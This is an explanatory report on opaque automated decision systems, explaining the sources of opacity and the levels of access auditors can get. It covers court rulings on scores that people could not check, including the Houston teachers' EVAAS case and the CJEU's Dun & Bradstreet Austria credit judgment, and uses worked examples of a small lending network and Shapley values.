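# Audit rights and documentation requirements for opaque automated decision systems

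## What makes a decision system opaque, and what records and audits can show

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score, ranking or recommendation used to make one. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers use them to sort job applications, and welfare offices use them to choose which claims to check for fraud. In parts of the United States, judges see a software estimate of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Usually one organisation, the provider, develops the system and puts it on the market, and another, the deployer, uses it. A person whom the system turns down normally deals with the deployer, whose staff may understand the software little better than that person does.

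A system is opaque when people cannot follow the reasons for its decisions. Lawmakers and public bodies have tried three remedies: duties to keep and disclose records, assessments of likely harm before a system is used, and audit rights for outsiders. How well each works depends on why the system is opaque.

### Three sources of opacity

In an influential 2016 article, the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to secrecy, a lack of expertise, and the scale and form of machine learning models.

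The simplest source of opacity is secrecy, when a company or agency knows how its system works but does not disclose it. One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that the American justice system uses in bail and parole decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company released it instead of keeping it as a trade secret.

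Disclosing a system's code does not make it transparent to people who lack the expertise to understand it. Several American states decide who qualifies for public benefits using software in which programmers have written the rules as code. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, and traces the typical failures of such platforms to wrongly coded rules or to policy that the software distorted. A claimant who received the full source code would not find the mistake, but a programmer who also knew benefits law probably could.

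Developers build a machine-learning model by running a training procedure that adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs fit past examples, rather than by writing rules. The result may be unreadable even to the people who ran the procedure. Amazon once trained a tool for screening job applicants on ten years of CVs. The tool marked down applications that alluded to women's colleges or sports, and, as Rystrøm and colleagues note, no single rule in the model contained the bias. Publishing such a model, or hiring an expert to read it, therefore helps less than one would hope.

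A system can be opaque for several of these reasons at once. A town that licenses a vendor's secret neural network faces all of them, and a court order that lifts the secrecy leaves the other sources of opacity in place.

### What an expert can read from a model

Learned models vary widely in how easily a person can see how they reach a prediction. A rule list is a short series of if-then statements. Rudin prints a complete one that the CORELS algorithm learned from Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. A defendant can check in a minute which rule applied and can dispute whether it should have. On records from Broward County, Florida, the rule list's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

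A scoring formula adds up points. Another of Rudin's examples has five lines, which give points for prior arrests, for arrests under local ordinances and for an age of 18 to 24 at release, and subtract one for an age of 40 or more. The total converts into a probability of arrest within three years. A 22-year-old with no prior arrests scores one point, which means a risk of 50.0%, while a 45-year-old with none scores minus one, which means a risk of 11.9%. Logistic regression works in much the same way, but with decimal weights. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses it to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and auditors can look up which facts raise a score. Formulas become unreadable as they grow, because nobody can take in a thousand weights at a glance.

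A decision tree takes each case through a series of questions to an answer, so an expert can trace one person's path. Many tree-based models, however, average the answers of hundreds of trees. An expert can still read each tree, but no single path leads to the average, so Rystrøm and colleagues put random forests, the best-known models of this kind, in the same black-box class as neural networks. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units that compute weighted sums. Experts can read every weight, but they cannot match a weight to a fact about the applicant the way they can match a line in a scoring formula.

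Researchers disagree about whether high accuracy requires models that are hard to interpret. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity, at least when the data are structured, meaningful facts, and reports never having found a high-stakes application that needed a full black box. Rystrøm and colleagues consider some trade-off between accuracy and simplicity inevitable, and add that a simple model often reaches acceptable accuracy by fitting the majority and neglecting minorities and unusual cases. The comparison with COMPAS supports Rudin's view for the short tables of facts behind many bail, credit and benefit decisions, but is much weaker evidence about systems that process photographs or free text.

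### A decision reproduced without a reason

A network small enough to work by hand shows what is peculiar about the neural case. Suppose a lender's network takes two facts about each applicant, the years in the current job (J) and the number of open loans (L). Two hidden units, A and B, each form a weighted sum and turn any negative result into zero:

A = max(0, 0.8J − 1.2L + 0.5)

B = max(0, −0.4J + 0.9L − 0.3)

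The output is a score, 1.1A + 1.5B + 0.2, and the lender approves any applicant who scores at least 1.5. Training set the nine numbers in these formulas, which are called the network's weights. A and B are the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each applicant between input and output.

For an applicant with three years in the job and two loans, A is 2.4 − 2.4 + 0.5 = 0.5, and B is −1.2 + 1.8 − 0.3 = 0.3. The score is 0.55 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 1.20, and the lender refuses the loan. Anyone who has the weights and the logged inputs can repeat the sum and get 1.20. This check can reveal an altered score, a switched model or a mistyped input. Rudin calculates that even if clerks get only 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires contain at least one mistake.

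But why did the lender refuse? Here is what happens when the number of loans changes and the job stays at three years.

| Open loans | A | B | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0 | 2.07 | Approved |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.20 | Refused |
| 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.00 | Approved |

The applicant would have been approved with one loan fewer or one loan more, so "too many loans" is no better a reason for refusal than "too few". The weights do not settle which reason is right, because loans count against the applicant in A and in the applicant's favour in B, and nobody decided what A or B stands for. The effect of time in the job also varies: a fourth year would raise this applicant's score to 1.63, enough for approval, but would cut the score of someone with three loans from 2.00 to 1.51.

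A patient reader could still work through this network. Each unit is either at zero or above it, so there are at most four cases, each with a simple formula. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, the philosopher Søgaard concludes that only size stops experts from following a network's inferences, and that neither its nonlinear functions nor its meaningless hidden units would be enough to do so. The number of possible cases can double with every unit, so twenty units allow up to about a million, and large language models have billions of weights. Søgaard treats how training arrived at the weights as a separate puzzle. Networks learn from small batches of data in random order, the order affects the result, and developers often keep no record of it.

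For the refused applicant, how the system was trained may matter more than how large it is. A full map of the four cases would show what to change, but not whether the lender's experience justifies preferring one loan or three to two. The dip at two loans might reflect real defaults, or a few unusual files in the training data.

Even reproducing an output takes some care. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) write that reproduction can fail after an incident because the system picks its outputs partly at random, a database has changed since, or the provider has updated the model without telling anyone. Deployers also rarely store activations. This hardly matters for the lender's network, because anyone can recompute them if the lender has kept the old weights.

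The usual substitute for a readable model is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the decision that a separate method produces afterwards. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes one case in ten. It may also agree for the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS scores and took the result as evidence that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. That is a fair point about how the tool computes its score, but it does not answer the complaint that the tool's errors fall unequally, which can be assessed without knowing how the tool works. Laws that entitle individuals to an explanation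 face the same problem, since the explanation given may not describe how the model reached its decision.

### Records, assessments and audits

A documentation duty is a legal or contractual requirement to keep specified records about a system and show them to specified people. Its effect depends on which records it covers. If the lender must keep inputs, scores and old versions of the weights, an outsider can reproduce any refusal. If it must also keep its training data and test results, the outsider can begin to examine whether the dip at two loans had any basis.

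An algorithmic impact assessment normally takes place before a system is used, and sets out whom the system may harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four British regulators, mentions one that the National Health Service was trying out for access to a planned collection of medical images. Such an assessment can address risks that no test would yet detect, but it is a forecast, often made by the organisation that wants the system.

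An audit examines a system against stated criteria. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, divides audits into governance audits, which check policies and paperwork; empirical audits, which measure inputs and outputs; and technical audits, which examine the code, data or model. The criteria matter as much as the method. ProPublica found that COMPAS produced different rates of false alarms for different racial groups, and its developer answered that the scores were equally well calibrated for each. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses this dispute to show that analysts can draw opposite conclusions from the same data when nobody has fixed the definition of fairness. The Forum says that without agreed standards an audit can offer advice but no assurance. Audit findings also go out of date, since some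 providers retrain their models every week or even every day.

Auditors differ in whom they answer to. An internal auditor works for the provider or deployer. A commissioned auditor is an outsider appointed by the organisation. Google, for example, promised the British competition authority that it would appoint a trustee to check how it developed its new advertising technology. An independent auditor, such as a regulator, researcher or journalist, has no obligation to the organisation. Australia's competition regulator inspected the hotel site Trivago's algorithms and found that they favoured hotels that paid higher commissions. The *Wall Street Journal* had no power to inspect TikTok's algorithms in 2021, so it set up 100 automated accounts and watched what the app recommended. A third-party audit is carried out by somebody independent of both provider and deployer. A commissioned auditor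 can formally meet that definition while still hoping that the organisation will hire it again.

Auditors also differ in what they can see. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and look at outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and activations. Grey-box access lies between the two. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a partial view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities behind an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun instead use it for access to a deployer's logs and settings without any view of the model's internals, so the term is ambiguous on its own. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code and documentation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats this as separate from the other levels, each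 of which includes the one below it.

In the lender's case, an auditor with black-box access could find the dip at two loans by submitting invented applicants. With white-box access, the auditor could see how A and B produce the dip, but would need the training data to learn where it came from. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum because it yields evidence about the actual system under audit. Researchers have run experiments on how much the deeper levels of access add.

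In practice, auditors who are more independent, and so freer to criticise, tend to get less access, although regulators can be an exception. Vadlamani and colleagues match internal teams with white-box access, trusted third parties with grey-box access, and outside researchers and civil society with black-box access. An audit right is meant to change this by giving auditors an enforceable entitlement to the data, records, people or model access that an audit needs. Without one, access depends on the developer's discretion, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes of the most advanced AI systems.

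### Interests against disclosure

Organisations that resist disclosure have some legitimate reasons. A company that sells predictions may lose its business once customers can copy the formula, and even Rudin, a critic of secrecy, sees no clear way to make money from a three-rule list. Training data and logs contain other people's personal records, and sharing them with more auditors creates more chances for a leak. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators can work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns, and that those who test its safety filters learn how to get round them. People who know a system's rules may also game them, and the British regulators add that rival sellers who can see each other's pricing algorithms may find it easier to collude. Rudin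 answers that a system open to gaming was probably badly designed, since whatever raises a credit score ought to make the borrower more creditworthy. That argument works less well for fraud detection, where publishing a list of warning signs mostly helps fraudsters. Charnock and colleagues think that familiar safeguards such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms can probably contain the security risks. These safeguards would allow auditors access but would not help applicants who want to see the formula.

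## Houston's teacher scores and the right to check a decision in court

The Fourteenth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids states from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. The core of due process is a meaningful chance to be heard, which is hard to have when the case against someone is a score that nobody can check. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether a school district could end teachers' contracts based on such a score.

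### A score nobody in Houston could recompute

The number came from EVAAS, the Educational Value-Added Assessment System, which the district licensed from the software company SAS. A value-added model estimates how much a teacher contributed to pupils' progress in standardised tests. Roughly, EVAAS compared the average growth of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, to produce an index with five ratings. An index of 2 or more meant "well above" average growth, and anything under −2 meant "well below".

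Suppose a class fell 3 points short of average growth. With a standard error of 1.5, the teacher's index would be −2.0 and the rating "below". If the standard error were 1.4, the index would be −2.14 and the rating "well below". The teachers' expert, Rothstein, saw no meaningful difference between indexes of −2.01 and −1.99, although they receive different ratings.

From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal in Houston. In 2012 the district made low value-added growth a ground for not renewing a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of its ineffective teachers, defined in its monitoring system as those scoring −2.00 or lower. It judged principals partly on whether the district met this target. The district never came close to the target, but the share of "ineffective" teachers who left rose from 20.3% to 25.0% over three school years. The district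 maintained that it dismissed nobody on the score alone, but its letters to four teachers gave lack of student progress or low value-added growth as the basis for termination.

SAS kept its equations, source code and decision rules secret from the district as well as from the teachers. The district admitted that it neither verified the scores nor paid anyone else to, and that no teacher could successfully recompute a score. Even the teachers' expert, who had far more access to the code than a teacher could get, failed to reproduce the scores.

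Even if SAS had published its code, teachers could not have verified their scores from the code alone, because each score also depended on other people's data. The district told teachers that correcting one teacher's data would require paying to reanalyse the whole district, which might change everybody else's results. To verify one score, a teacher would have needed the test results of every pupil in the comparison, including pupils elsewhere in Texas. The pupils' privacy would have been an obstacle to getting those results.

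### How the court reasoned

Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith first concluded that the teachers' job security was property that the amendment protects. The district could end a continuing contract only for good cause, and a fixed-term contract protected its holder until the term ran out. The teachers did not have to wait until the district dismissed them, because a realistic threat of dismissal is enough when the plaintiff seeks an injunction rather than damages.

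Smith then had to decide how much process the district owed the teachers. The federal appeals court for the region had long held that a school must give the cause of a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it. Texas law already provided a hearing and the right to cross-examine witnesses. The teachers argued that these protections were inadequate for someone who could not find out whether the score was right, and Smith agreed.

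Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had received a description of the laboratory's methods and had cross-examined its director, but the appeals court still overturned the dismissals because due process required that they have a chance to test the samples themselves. Houston's teachers had received similar material: an overview of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the pupils linked to them. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because academics were still arguing over whether value-added models measure good teaching, whereas nobody seriously disputes that a laboratory can detect cocaine in urine.

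The district objected that the Constitution does not entitle anyone to reproduce a score to the last decimal place. Smith replied that EVAAS scores ran to two decimal places, so an error of one hundredth could change a rating. The district also argued that the score was one factor that a hearing officer might ignore. Smith did not believe that any hearing officer would feel free to ignore it, given the district's official goal of removing most low scorers.

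On the trade secrets, the district argued that the teachers could not use the Constitution to put SAS out of business. Smith accepted this, but held that the company's secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. If a public body makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that rule out a fair process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The duty therefore falls on the agency that chose the software. SAS could keep its code, but the district would have to stop using a score it could not let people check.

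This right is narrow. Smith used "accurate" to mean that the software had calculated a score correctly, using SAS's own method and the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the method measured good teaching. The Constitution requires only a rational link between a policy and a legitimate aim, and one of the teachers' own experts had conceded that EVAAS scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. Smith also dismissed the claims that the system was too vague and that it violated equal protection. A crude score would therefore probably have survived the challenge if teachers could have recomputed it.

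Smith refused the district's request to reject the surviving claim without a trial, but he never reached a final decision on it or said exactly which data or code would have been enough. The two sides settled in October 2017, after the district had dropped its contract with SAS, and the teachers did not learn how SAS had calculated their scores. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, the district promised not to use value-added scores to terminate a teacher who has no means of independently testing or challenging the score. It also agreed to set up a panel on teacher appraisal and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The local union's president, Zeph Capo, expected the settlement to end dismissals based on the scores altogether, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. American School & University's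 *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) describes the deal more broadly, as an end to the scoring system.

### Written warnings in Wisconsin

A year earlier, Wisconsin's highest court had allowed the use of a secret score in criminal sentencing, where more was at stake. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report rated him high on all three COMPAS risk scales, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the score because its developer, Northpointe, would not reveal how it weighted the factors.

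In *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the court, rejected the argument. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, one of which listed 12 previous arrests. He could correct the answers and argue that other evidence showed the risk score was wrong. The sentencing judge had also said after sentencing that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

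Bradley did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must carry a written notice that the weighting of factors is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest the tool rates minority offenders disproportionately as high risk, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

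A judge who reads this notice learns that the score may be wrong, but not whether this defendant's score is accurate, too high or too low. The court had the same difficulty, because the secrecy left the parties unable to agree whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men. Bradley still concluded that using gender made the tool more accurate.

Citing *Loomis* in the Houston case, Smith described COMPAS as a factor that had not determined Loomis's sentence. The cases do differ, since Houston's official policy tied the score to dismissal, but the distinction is not very secure. The evidence that COMPAS had carried little weight came partly from the sentencing judge's own later statement, and a rule that depends on such statements gives officials a reason to play down how much they relied on a score.

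### Source code in New Jersey

New Jersey's intermediate appeals court went furthest towards opening the software to inspection. Corey Pickett was charged with murder after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City. Analysts could not interpret the DNA samples from the guns using conventional methods, so the State sent the data to a private firm, Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did.

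Before a jury could hear this evidence, the trial judge had to decide whether the relevant scientists generally accepted the method. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code to challenge the method. The company offered to let their expert read the code under supervision and take notes only by hand, with an automatic $1,000,000 penalty for any breach. Its co-founder, Mark Perlin, said the program had 170,000 lines and estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The judge refused the defence's request.

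In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. A defendant who shows a "particularized need" may have experts examine and run the code, and may see bug reports, change logs and test records, under a court order that keeps them confidential. A judge decides whether the need exists by considering the reasons and expert evidence for the request, how specific the request is, how the court can protect the company's secrets, and anything else particular to the case.

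The judges had good grounds for wanting more than the company's assurances. A likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against, whereas technicians can check a breathalyser against a blood test. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies that supported TrueAllele. Outsiders who examined a similar program, which New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions, found that it dropped some DNA locations from the calculation without any notice to the user. The city's medical examiner phased the program out. The judges also cited faults in a rival program, STRmix, but that example is weaker because, as they acknowledged, testing had exposed those faults before anyone read the code. STRmix (2021) also disputed some of what the briefs in the case had said about its software.

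Eighteen courts elsewhere had refused to order an independent review of TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey Appellate Division pointed out that none of them had looked into whether the code did what Perlin said it did.

### Access for one litigant, after the harm

Pickett won access only for his own experts, nearly four years after the shooting. Confidentiality orders of this kind normally stop experts from sharing what they find, so the next defendant may have to start again. The right also does not cover everyone affected by automated decisions. Due process binds only public bodies, so an applicant turned down by a private bank cannot invoke it.

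Access also helps only if somebody has the time and money to use it. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), Judge Marc Lemieux admitted STRmix evidence in a quadruple murder case after a twelve-day hearing. The defence's computer scientists said a comprehensive review of the software was essential, but Lemieux noted that none of them had completed one for the hearing.

In *State v. Arteaga*, a robbery case, the New Jersey Appellate Division (2023) extended its reasoning in *Pickett* to face recognition and granted the defense thirteen items, including the source code and error rates. The ruling came late for Francisco Arteaga. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024) reports that a judge had ordered him held in jail until his trial.

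On June 24, 2026, New Jersey's Supreme Court narrowed that approach. Police investigating a murder had run an Instagram photograph through face recognition software, which returned Tybear Miles as a possible match. One search ranked him eighth of ten. In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), Justice Fasciale, who had also written the *Pickett* opinion, held for a unanimous court that the State must disclose which tools it used and how it used them. He called this the minimum that a fair trial requires in most cases. The court did not yet order disclosure of the source code, because Miles did not know whether he needed it and the lower court had too little evidence to decide.

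This order of steps is sensible, since a defendant can hardly explain why they need a program's code if the program hasn't been named. But it depends on the police having kept records. When prosecutors in Miles's case asked the state police about the search, the police replied that they had no record of one.

### The same access to a neural network

Perlin described source code as step-by-step instructions that humans can read. Reviewers can compare these with the developer's published method, which is how they found that the New York program departed from its own. They would learn much less from a neural network's code, because what the network has learned is in its weights, and reviewers have no specification to compare the weights with.

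In *Arteaga*, the defence asked for a list of the measurements and "nodal points" that the software used to describe a face, and for the score given to each. That request makes sense if an engineer chose the features, but modern face recognition systems generally use neural networks that learn their own features from photographs and turn each face into a long row of numbers. The State might therefore be unable to supply a meaningful list even if it handed over everything it had.

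Access on the terms of *Pickett* would still be worth having. Experts could repeat the search, just as they could repeat the lender's calculation, and could test the system on thousands of other faces to see how often it picks the wrong person when an image is blurred or taken from an angle. Miles would probably find these error rates and the names of the people ranked above him more useful than the code, but he couldn't learn from them why the network ranked him eighth.

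Whether that would satisfy due process depends on what counts as an error. Under Smith's definition, a score is accurate if it is calculated correctly from correct data. A school district could therefore replace EVAAS with a neural network, let teachers rerun it, and perhaps meet the standard even if no one could give a reason for a score. If teachers must also be able to challenge the reason for a score, disclosing every weight would not be enough, and Smith's remedy would require the district to give up the network. Smith did not have to choose between these readings because the Houston teachers could not even repeat the calculation.

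## An Austrian credit score and the right to an explanation

American due process binds only public bodies. The European Union's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also requires private companies to give people an account of some automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this included a right to an explanation of one's own case. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that it did. The dispute was over a phone contract that cost €10 a month.

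### A good score and a refusal

An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, known in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as too low. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind its assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

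The agency had given her only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR. The ruling became final, but the agency supplied nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had already done enough.

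CK went back to court to have the ruling enforced. The Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also said the agency should produce the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. This was close to what Houston's teachers had lacked, and it raised the same difficulty, since most of those scores belonged to other people. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

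### Why a score counts as a decision

Strictly speaking, the phone operator had made the decision and Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied an assessment. The German credit agency SCHUFA had relied on the same distinction in an earlier case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman called OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

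The argument mattered because of Article 22 of the GDPR, which the CJEU had not interpreted before, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The article prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The right to information about a decision's logic is tied to the same definition of an automated decision. If SCHUFA made no decision, it owed OQ no explanation. The bank might owe her one, but it generally lacked the information.

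The CJEU closed this gap by treating the calculation of the score as a decision in itself if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low.

That condition weakens the rule, because a bank that treats the score as one consideration among several may fall outside it. Lenders and agencies therefore have a reason to understate how much a score counts, as officials in Wisconsin have had since *Loomis*. The German finding concerned what banks actually did with scores, which is harder to downplay than a stated policy, but an applicant cannot easily prove it.

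### What an explanation has to contain

In CK's case, the CJEU reasoned from the purpose of the information. A person subject to a permitted automated decision has the right to express a view on it and contest it, but these rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know why the decision went against them. The court therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

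The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which data the agency used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary applicant could not follow them. The agency must provide an adequate explanation even if its processing is complicated.

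The judges suggested that an explanation might be enough if it told applicants how far a change in their data would have altered the result. They left the Vienna court to decide whether that would be enough for CK. They also held that the agency must explain the difference between the favourable result it had sent her and the one that led to the refusal.

This right differs from the one in Houston, where a summary of the method had not satisfied the judge. The CJEU requires a summary and regards the full calculation as excessive. CK might therefore receive a clear explanation but have no way to tell whether it is true. The Vienna court had asked directly whether the information must be full enough for her to check it, but the CJEU answered only that the explanation must describe what the agency actually did.

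### Who may see the trade secrets

Checking whether an explanation is true therefore falls mainly to officials. If a company believes that an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the applicant may see all of it, part of it or, presumably, only a description.

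Under Austrian law, applicants generally had no right of access if it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU rejected this rule because the GDPR requires access and secrecy to be balanced case by case, and a member state cannot settle the result in advance. Protecting a secret may justify withholding some information but should not lead to a refusal to provide any.

This costs the applicant less than hiring experts to read source code under a confidentiality order, as Corey Pickett's lawyers sought to do in New Jersey, but its value depends on how well the official does the weighing. Officials had a mixed record in these two cases. Austria's data protection authority sided with CK, but the City of Vienna accepted the agency's unhelpful answer, and the authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint without making SCHUFA reveal its factors.

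### True statements that are not the reason

A counterfactual explanation tells people what change would have altered the outcome. Applicants can understand it, it does not have to reveal the formula, and anyone with access to the system can test it by entering the altered data. But it can be true and still leave out the reason for a decision.

Suppose a credit agency gives every applicant 70 points, adds 2 for each year at their current address and 10 if they are 40 or older, and subtracts 30 for an unpaid bill. Applicants need 50 points. One applicant is 31, has lived at the same address for four years and has an unpaid bill, so the score is 70 + 8 − 30 = 48, and the agency recommends a refusal.

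The applicant would have scored 50 with one more year at the address, or 58 at the age of 40. The agency could truthfully write "you would have passed if you had lived at your address for five years", or "you would have passed if you had been 40". But everyone starts with 70 points, so under these rules nobody without an unpaid bill can fail. The bill is the reason for the failure in any ordinary sense, and neither letter mentions it. If the bill belongs to somebody else with the same name, the applicant will never learn that there is a mistake to correct.

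Methods for generating counterfactuals usually look for the smallest change to the data that reverses the outcome. That change may not involve the fact that lowered the score most, and when several changes would work, the method's designer chooses which to report. An authority could reduce the problem by requiring the agency to report the effect of changing each item in turn, which here would immediately show how much the bill lowered the score (without it, the score is 78). This is harder for a neural network with hundreds of inputs, where the effect of one fact can depend on many others.

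### Dividing a score among its causes

The main alternative is to give each fact a share of the responsibility for the score. A popular way to do this is to use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members. The method starts from a comparison case and swaps in the applicant's facts one at a time, recording how much each swap changes the score. Since the order can affect the size of each change, the method averages over every possible order.

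The small lender's network described earlier, which approves scores of at least 1.5, shows how this works. It refused an applicant with three years in the job and two open loans. For comparison, it would approve a customer with five years in the job and three loans.

| Years in job | Open loans | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (comparison) | 3 (comparison) | 1.79 |
| 3 (applicant) | 3 (comparison) | 2.00 |
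| 5 (comparison) | 2 (applicant) | 2.51 |
| 3 (applicant) | 2 (applicant) | 1.20 |

If the number of loans changes first, the score rises from 1.79 to 2.51, a gain of 0.72. If it changes second, the score falls from 2.00 to 1.20, a loss of 0.80. The Shapley value for loans is the average:

(0.72 − 0.80) / 2 = −0.04

The same calculation for the job gives (0.21 − 1.31) / 2 = −0.55. The two values add up to −0.59, which is the gap between the two customers' scores.

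An applicant who received these figures would conclude that the loans hardly mattered, although one loan more or fewer would have meant approval. The arithmetic is right, but two large opposing effects have almost cancelled out. The figures also depend on which customer the applicant is compared with. If that customer has five years in the job and one loan, and scores 3.83, the same applicant's loans account for −1.095 and the job for −1.535, so the loans look like a serious problem. In practice the software usually averages over a sample of past applicants, which somebody still has to choose.

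Larger networks have the same problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) examines a family of methods that includes the standard software for Shapley values. It proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, these methods can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how the output would change if an input changed. They may do much better on a particular network, but the applicant has no way of knowing whether this is true of theirs. The researchers found that running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can answer such questions better, which favours the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested.

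Different explanation methods also give different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six popular methods on four datasets, including German loan records and the records ProPublica used to examine COMPAS. The methods often gave different results for which facts mattered most, and practitioners tended to settle these conflicts by rules of thumb. Companies can also deliberately produce plausible explanations that conceal what a model relies on.

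The words "actually applied" therefore set a demanding standard. A bank that refuses loans with a neural network could easily give applicants a short, readable list of factors, but the list may not reflect how the network reached its decision. The bank could just as easily disclose every weight, but the CJEU rejected that sort of answer. Counterfactuals obtained by running the network itself are probably the safest way to comply, as long as the bank reports enough of them. If a model can't be summarized accurately, the ruling seems to imply that a company shouldn't use it for these decisions, though the judges did not say so.

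### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, for people who believe that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The right applies to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

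Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not require the decision to be based solely on automated processing. A caseworker who refuses a benefit after considering a risk score would still owe an explanation. But the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published a commentary arguing that Article 86 may therefore add little to the GDPR in practice. That seems right for credit scores after the SCHUFA ruling, but less so for decisions in which officials use their own judgment.

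Article 86 also brings back the problem that the CJEU dealt with in SCHUFA, since it places the duty on the deployer, who may know little about how the system works. The technical file that the Act requires providers to keep is meant for the authorities, not for applicants. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The text of Article 86 does not go that far, and mentions neither the data used nor what would have changed the result.

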